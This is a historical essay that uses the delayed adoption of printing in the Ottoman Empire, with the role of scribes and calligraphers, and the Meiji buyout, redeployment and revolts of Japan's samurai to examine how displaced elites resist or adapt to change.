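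Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) treats the story of a sultans' ban on printing as a rumour. It began among early modern European scholars trying to explain why the Ottomans did not print. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians turned it into accepted fact. Schwartz finds no support for it in the surviving sources.

Pektaş quotes one of the European stories and calls it fabricated. In 1691 the English writer Robert Midgley wrote that a Jewish printer from Holland had brought presses to Istanbul, and that the grand vizier had him hanged, saying it would be cruel to let one man take the bread from the mouths of 11,000 scribes.

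The theory doesn't depend on the edict, because never licensing an Arabic-script press would have had the same effect. Coşgel and colleagues point out that Müteferrika asked for permission and that the sultan promised in his reply that printing would be "unveiled like a bride". They take this to mean that he was lifting a serious restriction. But the Jewish printers of the 1490s had also obtained a sultan's decree, so a licence may have been normal for anyone opening a press. The sultans also didn't object to printed Arabic as such. In 1588 Murad III allowed two Italian merchants to sell books printed in Arabic script.

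### Were the scribes to blame?

Pektaş considers the threat to copyists, calligraphers and illuminators, who had close ties to the palace, an important reason for the delay in adopting print, but not the only one. Their numbers are uncertain. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian who visited in the late seventeenth century, put the number of people making manuscripts in Istanbul at 80,000. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* repeats a figure of 80,000 scribes for the whole empire, with 6,000 in the capital. The Ottoman traveller Evliya Çelebi counted only about 60 bookshops in the city in 1630.

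Weak demand may explain as much as the scribes do. In the early 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland found a handsome Arabic edition of the physician Avicenna, printed in Rome, in an Istanbul bookshop. He was astonished to learn that Muslim readers preferred manuscripts even when the printed book was much cheaper. Müteferrika's sales also suggest weak demand. He printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works between 1729 and 1742, and low sales helped to close the press a few years after he died. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, they should have bought more. But this evidence is limited because his licence excluded Islamic law, theology, commentaries on the Qur'an and hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds). These were probably among the books that Muslims most wanted.

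İstanbul Tarihi doubts that scribes or scholars delayed printing, arguing that few people could read and that religious students already had the books they needed. The chief jurist issued a legal opinion in favour of Müteferrika's press, and leading scholars wrote in support of it. But İstanbul Tarihi accepts that many people opposed printing for economic reasons, and says that excluding religious books solved the problem. The scribes may therefore have had enough influence to win a concession but not enough to keep the press out.

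There is no good evidence that the scribes used force. The press survived Istanbul's 1730 rebellion untouched, despite a story that 6,000 copyists joined the rebels and wrecked it. The Paris legend has the same number, so the story may have come from there. Rebels did sack the state press in 1808, along with barracks and other symbols of military reform.

### Scribes and scholars at the press

Many of the scribes and religious scholars who supposedly feared printing presses went to work at them once they opened. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) traces them through the records of the state's Imperial Press. The legal opinion of 1727 had already given three senior judges the job of checking Müteferrika's books. At the Imperial Press, a corrector revised the handwritten text, comparing manuscripts where they differed. A collator checked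 the corrected text against the original, usually by reading it aloud, and both then checked the printed pages for mistakes. Learned copyists had always done much the same work. Many typesetters were imams and preachers, because typesetting required good readers.

The scholars soon treated the press as part of their own profession. Work there helped them win promotion as judges and professors, and in 1852 one lecturer asked to be a corrector without pay and got the post. Mehmed Esad Efendi, a scholar whose father had headed the booksellers' guild, directed the press from 1831 to 1837. He complained about foreigners, suggesting that Alexandre Blaque, who edited the government gazette's French edition, was embezzling money, and arguing that foreigners were taking jobs from better-qualified Ottomans.

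As in Europe, designing type gave work to very few calligraphers, but lithography, which reached Istanbul in 1831, required a calligrapher for every book. The calligrapher wrote out each page on special paper, and the printer transferred the writing to a stone and printed copies that looked handwritten. Başaran cites an estimate that lithography cost about a tenth as much as copying by hand.

In 1847 the government gave the calligrapher Ahmed Rakım Efendi a salary for writing out textbooks and promised him a teaching post. Other calligraphers lettered banknotes. *Matbaacı Osman Bey* (Kuran-Burçoglu 2002) reports that Hafız Osman Zeki Bey, a palace calligrapher, was the first person in the empire to get permission to print the Qur'an and that he founded his own press. *Writing on the Stone* (2023), a history of scribes in the printing trade, finds that they began as freelancers, then moved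 into permanent jobs, and in the twentieth century opened their own shops, where they also lettered business cards and invoices. Their trade ended in 1928, when Turkey replaced the Arabic script with the Latin alphabet.

As in Europe, the people who adapted are the easiest to trace, in this case because many signed the books they lettered. But one calligrapher could now letter an entire edition, so a book printed in 500 copies provided one lettering job instead of 500 copying jobs. The decline was slow, though, and in 1893 a buyer could still easily find manuscripts at Istanbul's booksellers.

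### How far the scribes stopped printing

The Ottoman case gives only weak support to the claim that a displaced elite can stop a technology. The scribes had no power to forbid printing, nobody has found the supposed ban on it, and a small market that preferred manuscripts explains at least part of the delay. The political-loser argument may still explain why the sultans were slow to adopt printing, but in that case they were protecting their own revenue, and the scribes benefited only incidentally.

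The best evidence of the scribes' influence is the exclusion of Islamic subjects from printing, which lasted until 1802. İstanbul Tarihi interprets this as a government concession to the scribes, though Başaran is less sure. If it was, Istanbul's copyists won a reserved market for 75 years, larger than the short list of titles that Genoa's scribes had asked for.

Whatever caused the delay, calligraphers were lucky that lithography, a later kind of printing, needed a fresh handwritten copy of every book. Lithography was invented in the 1790s, so nobody could have foreseen this in 1727.

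## Buying out the old elite: samurai stipends, bonds and new posts

Japan's samurai lost their income by government decree, whereas scribes had lost their work to a machine. The government tried to soften the loss by commuting the samurai's stipends, replacing a yearly payment with a fixed sum in bonds. It also placed many of the abler men in new ministries, schools and banks, which Yamada calls elite redeployment. Four major revolts broke out within a year of the final commutation in 1876, but the great majority of samurai took no part.

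### The samurai by 1868

Samurai families made up about 5 percent of the population. Their ancestors were warriors who lived on the land until around 1600, when the daimyo, the lords of Japan's 250 to 300 domains, moved them into towns. Once the civil wars ended, the daimyo employed them as officials. By the 1860s a samurai might manage his lord's finances and have no experience of combat. His family lived on a hereditary stipend, which the domain measured in koku of rice. One koku, about 180 litres, was roughly what an adult ate in a year. The family received the stipend whether or not he held a post, and a post brought extra pay.

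The domains could not really afford this. Before 1871 more than three-quarters of them owed more than a year's revenue, and many had been cutting stipends for some time. Before 1869 the new government had already cut stipends almost to subsistence in the domains it defeated in the civil war after the Restoration. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes one family from the defeated domain of Nihonmatsu. The father, its chief fiscal officer, had a hereditary stipend of 65 koku and another 35 for his post. By the early 1870s his son, Abei Iwane, had a hereditary stipend of 16 koku. For families like his, much of the loss came before the buyout began.

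The men who ended the system were samurai themselves, mostly from the lower ranks of two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. Yamada explains that lower samurai there had gained experience making policy while their hereditary superiors kept formal authority. These lower samurai had little reason to preserve a hierarchy that had held them back.

The government removed the lords, or daimyo, first. In 1871 it abolished their domains and sent its own governors to replace them. The daimyo kept their private fortunes and received pensions and a place in a new peerage. All of them accepted peacefully. Yamada, following the historian Hiroki Ochiai, thinks many were relieved to be rid of their domains' debts. Only the ruler of Satsuma, Shimazu Hisamitsu, complained in public, and the government made him a cabinet adviser.

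The government had now taken over paying the stipends, which made up between a quarter and a third of its spending in the 1870s. Ministers wanted that money for industry and a modern army.

### From a voluntary offer to a compulsory one

In December 1873 the government offered samurai with stipends under 100 koku six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8 percent, if they gave up their stipends. It hoped they would use the cash to buy public land and forest, which it was selling cheaply. In 1874 it extended the offer to all samurai.

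Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* puts the take-up at about a third of those eligible. Sakeda and Akita cite a count of 94,656 men over three years, less than a quarter of the 400,000 samurai families. Double counting may explain the gap, because a man could apply for the cash and the bonds separately. Officials recorded 135,888 requests, about a third of 400,000.

Officials resisted when some samurai asked to give up their stipends. Abei was farming and raising silkworms when he applied, and the prefectural authorities in Fukushima tried to talk him out of it, probably out of concern for his welfare. Other applicants withdrew their petitions. Abei wrote to the governor, "There is nothing in what you have stated that I can respect," and cited the government's own ordinances against him. He argued that unearned income weakened the samurai and was unfair to everyone who paid for it. The governor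 finally gave in, and Abei later became vice-president of the lower house of parliament. Sakeda and Akita present him as unusual even among the 10 to 20 percent of local samurai who were willing to give up their stipends, but his case shows that people can accommodate change out of conviction as well as calculation.

In 1876 the government made commutation compulsory for everyone still drawing a stipend. It paid entirely in bonds, on a scale that favoured small stipends. The size of a family's stipend determined both how many years' income its bond was worth and what interest the bond paid. The shares in the last column are the product of the two.

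| Yearly stipend (yen) | Years' income in bonds | Bond (yen) | Interest rate | Interest a year (yen) | Share of old income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 280 | 7% | 19.60 | 98% |
| 60 | 12 | 720 | 7% | 50.40 | 84% |
| 120 | 11 | 1,320 | 6% | 79.20 | 66% |
| 850 | 8 | 6,800 | 6% | 408 | 48% |
| 6,000 | 7 | 42,000 | 5% | 2,100 | 35% |
| 80,000 | 5 | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 25% |

A family on 20 yen a year lost 40 sen (0.40 yen), while a former lord on 80,000 yen lost 60,000. The lord was still very rich and still had his title. People whose stipends were granted only for life or for a few years received smaller bonds.

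Samurai who cooperated early did worse. Under the 1873 offer, a man with a 20-yen stipend received 120 yen, 60 of it in bonds that paid 4.80 yen a year. If he waited until 1876, he received a bond for 280 yen. The early taker had cash in hand and a chance at cheap land, but he gave up his stipend for less than half as much. Nobody in 1873 could have known that a better offer was coming, but a government that raises its offer after the first round teaches people to hold out.

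The figure of 98 percent makes the settlement look more generous than it was, for two reasons. The stipend had no end date, but the government could redeem the bonds, and by September 1891 it had repaid all those paying 7 percent. A family that had once received a stipend of 20 yen a year then had 280 yen in cash and needed to find another investment paying 7 percent to keep the same income. The old stipend was also often too small to live on. According to a footnote in *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period*, 310,971 former samurai received bonds worth 113 million yen, or about 363 yen each. At 7 percent, that paid about 25 yen a year, enough at early 1870s prices to buy about four koku of rice in Tokyo or seven in Nihonmatsu. The average samurai family had four or five members, so the interest might cover their rice and not much else.

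The government issued a small class of bonds at a special rate of 10 percent, and Basco and Tang's prefectural totals imply that about nine-tenths of them went to Kagoshima, the old Satsuma domain. The largest revolt began there a few months later, so generous terms alone did not prevent rebellion.

### Turning bonds into banks

The voluntary and compulsory commutations together cost about 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876 and six times the government's revenue. The state could not have paid that in cash. Bonds spread the cost over thirty years and cut the yearly bill from 34.6 million yen before the Restoration to 12.8 million.

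If hundreds of thousands of families had tried to sell their bonds at once, the price would have collapsed, and with it the value of their compensation. In 1876 the government therefore revised its banking law so that founders of a national bank could put up government bonds for as much as 80 percent of its capital and then issue banknotes. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. In 1879 samurai and nobles supplied 76 percent of their capital, and merchants less than 15 percent.

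The bonds may also have discouraged revolt, because they were promises from the government and a samurai who rebelled and failed could lose them. A samurai with shares in a bank that held a lot of government debt had a further reason to want that government to survive. This is only a plausible motive, and it did not stop samurai in Kagoshima from rebelling.

Samurai involvement in banking was also narrower than the 76 percent figure suggests. Only 27 percent of the bonds by value went into national banks, and a good deal of that belonged to former lords. The bonds paying 5 percent interest went to people whose stipends had been 1,000 yen or more, and Tokyo residents received 96 percent of these bonds. In 1884 Tokyo's 16 national banks held 28 million yen of capital, more than the country's other 126 combined.

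Many former lords invested in the Fifteenth National Bank, founded in 1877 with the heir to the Chōshū domain as its president. Yamada writes that the lords' money financed early railways and textile mills and encouraged more cautious investors to follow. But Basco and Tang write that the government used the bank for political purposes, and that railways and cotton mills raised their start-up money mainly by selling shares. They also find that output grew more slowly until 1890 in places where the 5 percent bonds were concentrated and railways came early.

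Smaller holders had a harder time. Prices rose quickly from 1877 to 1881, while the interest on the bonds stayed the same. If prices rose by half, 19.60 yen in interest would buy what about 13 yen had bought before. Some samurai sold their bonds at a discount, and Yamada reports that many who did not understand markets lost theirs in speculation.

Basco and Tang mainly study how this new capital affected the economy. The bonds went to samurai, who lived where their lords had settled them centuries earlier, so a prefecture's share had little to do with its wealth. Tokyo received 40.42 yen of bonds per resident, Osaka 1.16 and rural Yamanashi 0.14. The study compares 38 prefectures by the value of their bonds in 1876 and their railway stations by 1885, both per head, and follows their output until 1940. In prefectures with both bonds and railways, services such as shops, transport and finance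 grew faster, farming grew more slowly, and workers left the land. The shift was strongest before 1890 and still visible in the 1920s, but total output per head grew no faster in these prefectures than elsewhere.

When Basco and Tang use bank capital in place of bonds, the gain in services disappears, and they suggest that much of the growth may have been in banking itself. They have only one year of data from before the compulsory commutation, and the railways arrived at about the same time as the bonds, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. They track prefectures rather than people, so their results don't show whether samurai gained. The buyout looks roughly neutral for national growth, but it did stop the government from spending a third of its budget on a hereditary class.

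### New posts for former retainers

In Yamada's account, redeployment differs from buying people off because the government expected something useful in return. An official who keeps his old privilege still costs the state money, while one who moves to a tax office or a school does work the new state needs.

The new state needed many administrators, and samurai knew how to run local government. Yamada cites an estimate by the sociologist Saburō Yasuda that the state took in about 30 percent of former samurai. They initially held nearly 80 percent of public jobs, although the government had declared all classes equal. The Restoration had overthrown the shogun, the military ruler, but a number of his officials who had studied Western subjects returned to Tokyo as junior policymakers under the men who had defeated them.

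The new jobs also broke old loyalties. A samurai who had served his lord, as his father had, now answered to a ministry and might have colleagues from domains that had been his enemies. The government kept these men out of the army, with at least one exception. It recruited poor samurai from the northeast, many of whose domains had fought against it in 1868, as farmer-soldiers to settle and guard the northern island of Hokkaido.

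Former samurai also turned to teaching, opening private schools that taught Japanese, Chinese and Western texts along with mathematics. By 1879 Japan had 677 private middle schools and only 107 public ones. Yamada writes that the government later took over most of the samurai-run schools. But *The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 percent of the country's secondary schools had a single teacher, and that about 630 private schools lost their status as secondary schools when the government began to enforce standards in 1879. By 1880 only 188 secondary schools remained, public and private. Some samurai may therefore have had income from their schools for only a few years.

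Yamada's explanation of why most samurai stayed quiet is persuasive but hard to test. The government hired many samurai and most did not rebel, but nobody has compared how often men with and without posts joined the revolts. Yamada cites an estimate that more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from state employment or business, but this covers the 1880s as well. Most of the banks opened after the 1876 decree, as did some of the largest relief projects. Posts that samurai already held in 1876 could have kept them at home that year, unlike loans they received in 1880. Nor did a post guarantee loyalty after a man left it, since the leader of the Satsuma revolt had earlier helped to run the new government.

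### Cheap relief for the rest

For samurai without money or administrative skill, the government had a programme called *shizoku jusan* (roughly, "providing former samurai with a livelihood"). It lent them money to start businesses, offered them land to clear and created some jobs in state projects. Some samurai daughters went to work in state-owned silk factories.

Farmers already owned most of the good land, so samurai who took up farming had to drain lakes or move to remote areas. One of the larger schemes, at Lake Inawashiro in Fukushima, began in 1879. Surveyors thought drainage would open up about 9,800 acres, and the prefecture offered families tools, expenses and up to seven acres each. An earlier project at Kojima Bay in Okayama had enlisted 144 former samurai, but by 1876 none was making a satisfactory living from his plot.

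Samurai who went into trade often had no experience of it. They opened curio shops, restaurants, tea rooms and fish markets, and a contemporary chronicle reports that many of these soon closed. In Okayama, officials wrote in 1883 that most of the local samurai were unemployed or doing menial work such as pulling rickshaws. An inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 found that only a few of the samurai who had received loans had achieved their goals, and he called the rest lazy. He had to report to Tokyo on how the policy was going, and it would have been awkward for him to blame the policy.

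A later, more balanced survey of 342 state-supported projects found that 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly and 35 percent had mixed results. Silk businesses did better than others because foreign demand was growing. Projects under former upper samurai generally did better than those under lower samurai, because the upper samurai had more capital and management experience. The government also hurt these businesses in the early 1880s by bringing inflation down so sharply that it caused a recession, just as many of them were trying to establish themselves.

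The programme was mediocre economic policy, but Yamada, following the historian Seiichi Andō, argues that even its failures served a political purpose. They gave poor samurai something to do and some reason to wait while the economy grew, at far less cost than stipends. The government ended the programme in 1890, when it no longer feared that samurai would act together. Yamada's standard is generous to the government, since nearly any outcome short of revolt would count as a success. The loans helped the government keep the peace for ten years, but they did little for samurai who ended up pulling rickshaws.

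### The next generation

The buyout ended the samurai's legal status and stipends, but their families kept a large share of the best positions. In *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change*, Matsumoto and Okazaki (2017) examined the family origins of 2,980 people who held a noble title or government award and appeared in a 1915 *Who's Who*, based on their fathers' status before the Restoration of 1868. Among those born before the Restoration, more than 60 percent were the sons of ordinary samurai. The share was lower among those born later, because the sons of commoners and the sons of lords and nobles both made up larger shares.

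Matsumoto and Okazaki also find that a father's old rank predicted his son's position within the elite better in the younger group than in the older one, while education mattered less. They conclude that a new regime opens up to talent while it is establishing itself and then accommodates the old upper class. That may be right, but inherited titles complicate the comparison. A lord's heir could enter the elite in childhood (the data include two four-year-old boys whose fathers had died), while a commoner of thirty in 1915 had had little time to earn an award.

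Ichimura and colleagues used five editions of the same directory, from 1903 to 1939, to study men who reached the top of business, government or the professions. Those born between 1876 and 1878 were infants or not yet born at the time of the compulsory commutation. Samurai families were about 5 percent of the population, but they produced 32 percent of the leading public servants in this group, 27 percent of the leading professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, and 12 percent of the high-income managers. A samurai's son was ten times as likely as a commoner's son to become a leading public servant.

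Few of these men inherited a post, since most samurai fathers had none to pass on. Ichimura and colleagues point to schooling instead. Until about the 1880s, nearly half of all secondary school pupils came from samurai families. Historians suggest that samurai parents wanted their sons to hold positions like those they had lost, perhaps understood the value of formal education sooner than others did, and had no farm or shop that needed the boys at home.

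Until 1891 the government allowed each prefecture only one publicly funded secondary school. Over the next ten years 37 prefectures opened a second, and Ichimura and colleagues tested its effect by comparing boys who turned 13 just before it opened with boys who turned 13 just after. Access to the new school raised the number of leading public servants from samurai families by 79 percent. Among commoners it produced more business managers and professionals but did not move many into government. In both groups the additional successes were sons of men outside the elite. School therefore seems to have given samurai families who had lost official work a way back into it.

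These studies describe the top of society. Only about 8 in 1,000 samurai sons born between 1876 and 1878 were listed in the directory in one of these fields, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 commoners. So samurai families could be heavily over-represented among ministers and judges even though most samurai sons led ordinary lives.

Still, the advantage outlasted the commutation bonds, the last of which the government repaid in 1906. Gregory Clark and Tatsuya Ishii (2012), cited by Ichimura and colleagues, traced the descendants of samurai and noble families through rare surnames and found them still over-represented among Japan's elites about a century later.

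## From armed revolt to party politics: the samurai who resisted

About 34,000 former samurai took up arms against the Meiji government between 1874 and 1877, while hundreds of thousands stayed at home. The rebels resented losing both their stipends and privileges that bonds could not replace. All of their revolts failed, but samurai who opposed the government with petitions and newspapers achieved more, and in 1881 the government promised a parliament.

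### What the bonds did not cover

Under the shoguns, only samurai could bear arms, hold office and draw hereditary stipends, as Ikegami explains in *Citizenship and National Identity in Early Meiji Japan, 1868-1889*. The privileges depended on one another. A samurai was paid because he owed his lord military service, so a government that let commoners fight would struggle to justify his stipend.

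As early as 1869, Japan's new leaders argued over who should serve in the army. Saigō Takamori and Ōkubo Toshimichi, both from Satsuma, wanted troops from the domains, while Ōmura Masujirō and Yamagata Aritomo, both from Chōshū, wanted conscripts. Assailants attacked Ōmura that autumn and he later died, but Yamagata carried out the plan for conscription. He came from a family of foot soldiers, at the bottom of the warrior class. Fuchinoue's *日本の内戦後平和構築における経済的側面*, a study of how Japan stopped having civil wars, cites an old suggestion that this background made it easier for Yamagata to ignore the samurai's pride.

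The conscription order of January 1873 made men of every class liable for military service at twenty. According to *Satsuma Rebellion* (Stanlaw, 2023), former samurai dismissed the new soldiers as "conscripted farmers". In 1871 the government had allowed samurai to cut off their topknots and leave their swords at home, and on 28 March 1876 it banned everyone except soldiers, police officers and people in ceremonial dress from carrying swords. The compulsory bonds followed four months later.

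The samurai lost their monopoly on office in law well before they lost it in practice, since they still filled most government posts. But the best posts went to men from Satsuma and Chōshū. *Democratic Trends in Meiji Japan* (Métraux, 2011) describes how leaders from Tosa and Saga, which had also helped to overthrow the shogun, had to accept a lesser role. Many samurai outside the two leading domains could therefore see that their class still governed Japan but that they had no part in it.

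### The quarrel over Korea

In 1873 Korea was rejecting the new Japanese government's attempts to change relations between the two countries, and several Japanese ministers wanted to punish it. Saigō offered to go there himself and provoke a violent incident, even if it cost him his life. A war would have given samurai a purpose again, which may explain part of its appeal. Other leaders stopped the plan when they returned from a tour of the United States and Europe. In October five members of the government resigned: Saigō, Itagaki Taisuke and Gotō Shōjirō of Tosa, and Etō Shinpei and Soejima Taneomi of Saga.

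These men lost the same argument and left office within days of one another, but they responded differently. Saigō went home to Satsuma. Itagaki and Gotō called for an elected assembly in January 1874. Etō joined their appeal, but a month later he was leading an armed revolt in Saga.

### The five revolts

Fuchinoue is the source for the leaders and most of the dates below, and Stanlaw is the source for the numbers. Stanlaw also dates the start of the Satsuma Rebellion to the first raid on the arsenals in January rather than to the fighting in February.

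| Revolt | Began | Leaders | Rebels | Main stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | February 1874 | Etō Shinpei, Shima Yoshitake | 3,000 | War with Korea; a military role for samurai |
| Shinpūren, in Kumamoto | 24 October 1876 | Ōtaguro Tomoo, Kaya Harukata | 170 | Defence of Japanese customs, including the sword |
| Akizuki, in Fukuoka | 27 October 1876 | Imamura Hyakuhachirō | Several hundred | Opposition to the sword ban and stipend cuts |
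| Hagi, in Chōshū | 28 October 1876 | Maebara Issei | Several hundred | Return of samurai privileges; opposition to modernization |
| Satsuma | January 1877 | Saigō Takamori | 30,000 | An explanation of an alleged plot to kill Saigō |

Two groups fought together in Saga. One wanted war with Korea and accused ministers of ending the debate by falsely claiming that Russia was a more urgent threat. The other complained that Tokyo was unsafe and offered to guard the emperor and their former lord. Its members acknowledged that the government no longer gave warriors a regular duty but said that loyal men could still serve, in effect asking for their old job back. Government troops put down the revolt within two weeks, and the government later executed its leaders, Etō and Shima.

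The Shinpūren, or League of the Divine Wind, were religious traditionalists. In June 1876 Kumamoto's officials had ordered men to cut their hair, which added a local grievance to the sword ban. The rebels attacked the army garrison and the homes of its commander and the prefectural governor, and lost the next day. Such a small band can hardly have expected to defeat a garrison, and their revolt looks expressive, meaning that they valued taking part for its own sake. But they may have hoped that others would follow, and within four days rebels in Akizuki and Hagi did. The government had learned of both plans in advance and suppressed the revolts quickly. *Fatal Optimism*, a book chapter on early Meiji rebels and assassins, attributes the rebels' uprisings partly to overconfidence.

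Satsuma was much harder to control. When Saigō resigned in 1873, many Satsuma men in the imperial guard and the police also resigned and went home with him. He set up private military schools to keep them occupied, and the prefecture's governor, Ōyama Tsunayoshi, supported him. In *中原尚雄の官歴再考*, a study of a policeman involved in the events that followed, Akiyama writes that the schools came to control most of the prefecture's government, and quotes a description of Kagoshima as a kind of independent country.

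The government sent 21 Kagoshima-born men, led by a police officer, to report on the schools and turn the rural samurai against them. It also tried to secretly move munitions out of Kagoshima. On 30 January 1877 about a thousand students from the schools seized government arsenals and a shipyard. Saigō's followers then captured some of the agents and concluded that they had come to assassinate him. According to Stanlaw, Saigō did not want another revolution but felt obliged to stand by his students. In February he set out for Tokyo with an army to confront the government.

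Saigō got no further than the neighbouring prefecture. His men besieged the garrison at Kumamoto for fifty days, which gave the government time to mobilize, and then retreated through the mountains of Kyushu. He died on 24 September with his last 300 men around him. About 60,000 government troops fought in the war, and more than 6,000 men died on each side.

The war cost the government about 42 million yen, a fifth of what it spent on ending the stipends. The government paid for much of the war by printing money. The inflation that followed reduced what the interest on the bonds could buy, even for samurai who had stayed loyal.

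If "several hundred" means about 400, the five revolts involved about 34,000 rebels, or one for every twelve of Japan's 400,000 samurai families. The share of samurai men who fought was probably lower, since many families had more than one man of fighting age. Without Satsuma, the total falls to about 4,000 rebels, or one for every hundred families. Including the volunteers from other parts of Kyushu who joined Saigō would raise that slightly.

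### Why the largest revolt came from Satsuma

Three of the five revolts began in domains that had helped to win the Restoration. No comparable revolt took place in the northeast, where the government had cut the stipends of defeated domains almost to subsistence level. The closest equivalent was a failed plot in Tokyo on 29 October 1876, led by Nagaoka Hisashige, a former retainer of the northeastern domain of Aizu. Hardship alone therefore does not explain where samurai revolted. Those in the northeast had already fought this government and lost, which probably made them more realistic about their chances.

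Satsuma's ordinary samurai had also done better than most. When the domain cut stipends after 1869, it reduced those of its leading families from 202,367 koku to 26,013 but raised the total for everyone else from 269,328 to 326,737. In 1875 the government made a concession by letting Satsuma's samurai sell their stipend rights, which it had forbidden elsewhere. Another concession, the special 10 percent bonds that went mostly to Kagoshima, followed on 11 December 1876, seven weeks before the students raided the arsenals. The bonds were for stipends that the old domain had allowed their owners to sell, and were worth ten years' income whatever the stipend's size.

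Under those terms the yearly interest equalled the whole of the old stipend. This was a large advantage for samurai on middling incomes. A man with a stipend of 120 yen a year would keep all of it, while a samurai elsewhere with the same stipend got 79.20. The poorest gained little. A man on 20 yen would receive 20 instead of 19.60, and his bond would be worth 200 yen instead of 280.

This counts against a purely economic explanation, though less than it appears to. The bonds were only a promise when the war began, because the first interest payment was not due until November 1877. Satsuma's samurai had shown little faith in such promises. Only 25 of them took the government's earlier voluntary offer, while 43 percent of samurai in Mie prefecture did. Fuchinoue also points out that the government would not have needed to make exceptions for Kagoshima unless its samurai were already discontented.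 The land tax reform of 1873 was another economic grievance. It hit Satsuma's samurai hard because they relied unusually heavily on income from land, according to Kumamoto City's short guide to the reforms.

Organization and regional power explain more. In most domains the samurai lived in a castle town, but in Satsuma many lived in the countryside. Miyazaki (1993), in *南九州諸藩における「武士」と「百姓」の一揆*, a study of protest in southern Kyushu, finds that perhaps a third of Satsuma's villagers were samurai, as were the village headmen. Saigō's schools therefore had recruits and local officials throughout the prefecture. Some of the men also had professional military experience. In 1871 the government assembled a guard from Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa to protect it while it abolished the domains, and Satsuma guardsmen were among those who left with Saigō in 1873.

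Satsuma also had more to lose politically. By 1876 it still had its own armed men and had not carried out many of Tokyo's reforms. Unlike samurai in the defeated domains, its samurai had put the new government in power and expected it to listen to them.

### Why the revolts stayed separate

The rebels could have caused the government much more trouble by acting together. In 1874 Etō asked Saigō for help, and Saigō refused. Shima also went to Saigō for help and was arrested in Kagoshima. When the revolts of October 1876 broke out, Saigō kept out of sight so that nobody would take his appearance as a call to arms. By the time he marched, the other rebels were dead or in prison, so the government could concentrate on him.

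Loyalty to a domain helped men organize locally but made cooperation between domains difficult. A Satsuma samurai knew his comrades from school or the guard, but he had little reason to trust men from Hagi, whose domain had been a rival as well as an ally.

The groups also wanted different things. Etō had been one of the government's boldest reformers and wanted Japan to expand abroad, while the Shinpūren wanted to keep foreign ideas out. Ghadimi (2019), in *Disorder and the Japanese Revolution, 1871–1877*, sees the violence as a fight over ideas. The old order had collapsed as foreign knowledge was pouring in, and people disagreed about who should decide what was just and whether Japan's past was still a guide. This explains well why the rebels had no common programme. But it may describe the leaders better than their followers, since the leaders wrote most of the manifestos and a retainer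 could follow his teacher into battle without having a view on Enlightenment ideas.

Satsuma officially went to war to ask about a plot against its own general, a particularly narrow reason that gave samurai in other domains little to fight for.

The conscript army won because it had better supplies and artillery and controlled the sea, while Saigō's men were short of ammunition, food and money. Former samurai never raised another army. The war showed that commoners could beat samurai, which removed one of the best arguments for keeping a warrior class.

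### Assassination and petitions

Assassination took far fewer people than a revolt, and samurai had used it since before the Restoration. In January 1874 a group led by Takechi Kumakichi, from Tosa, wounded the senior minister Iwakura Tomomi over the Korea decision. On 14 May 1878 six former samurai, five of them from Ishikawa prefecture, killed Ōkubo Toshimichi in his carriage in Tokyo. Ōkubo had been the most powerful man in the government and had helped defeat Saigō, his old friend.

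Ōkubo's killers carried a statement accusing officials of shutting down public debate and suppressing the people's rights, the same complaint Itagaki and his allies were making peacefully. Ōkubo's colleagues took over his work and kept his policies, so the murder achieved little beyond revenge.

Itagaki's campaign became the Freedom and People's Rights Movement. According to Métraux, it was neither very popular nor very democratic in its early years. Most members were former samurai from Tosa who doubted that ordinary people could take part in politics. Some claimed a right to revolt against tyranny, and the police arrested the more radical ones.

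The defeat of Satsuma changed the movement by showing that armed revolt was hopeless. Discontented samurai joined it, and so did wealthy farmers, who paid heavy land taxes and felt they got little in return. From 1878 elected prefectural assemblies gave the farmers a place to complain, and opposition newspapers spread the movement's arguments. In 1880 campaigners formed a League for Establishing a National Assembly, which claimed to represent more than 100,000 members of local groups and sent the government dozens of petitions.

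In 1881 a senior minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, proposed a cabinet answerable to parliament, as in Britain, and his colleagues forced him out. That October the emperor announced that Japan would have a constitution and a national assembly by 1890. Itagaki founded the Liberal Party in the same month, and Ōkuma soon set up a rival party.

The movement probably hastened the promise, but ministers also made it because they wanted Western governments to treat Japan as an equal and to revise the treaties that gave foreigners legal privileges there. Ikegami argues that the early Meiji leaders made concessions because their position was weak. In 1868, to hold their alliance of samurai together, they had promised in the emperor's name that public discussion would decide government policy. Their opponents could now demand that they keep their word.

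### Liberal politics or samurai opposition by other means?

The movement can be seen as a continuation of the Korea quarrel without weapons. Its founders had lost office and wanted it back. In *Meiji Politics*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin, Itagaki describes his aim as helping people to understand "the duty of participation in the burdens of the empire". This is closer to a samurai's idea of service than to a citizen's claim against the state. Etō moved from a petition to a revolt within a month, and he may not have thought he was changing sides.

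But this reading doesn't fit the movement's later years well. By 1881 villagers were writing constitutions. One of the best known came from Itsukaichi, west of Tokyo, where Chiba Takusaburō worked on a draft with local people. He was the younger son of a low-ranking samurai from Sendai and had fought on the losing side in the Restoration war. He then studied medicine, Buddhism and Russian Orthodox Christianity, went to prison, failed in business and became a schoolteacher. His draft promised everyone equal protection under a single law, with no special rights for any region, family or person, which meant giving up any claim to the old samurai privileges.

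Farmers gave the movement a cause that had little to do with lost rank. In Fukushima in 1882 they boycotted taxes for a road whose route local leaders disliked, and hired lawyers when the authorities arrested protesters. The protest later turned violent, and the police arrested thousands. In 1884 poor farmers in Chichibu, northwest of Tokyo, attacked landlords over the seizure of their land. Itagaki dissolved the Liberal Party that year rather than be associated with such violence, a sign that its founders were less radical than many of their followers.

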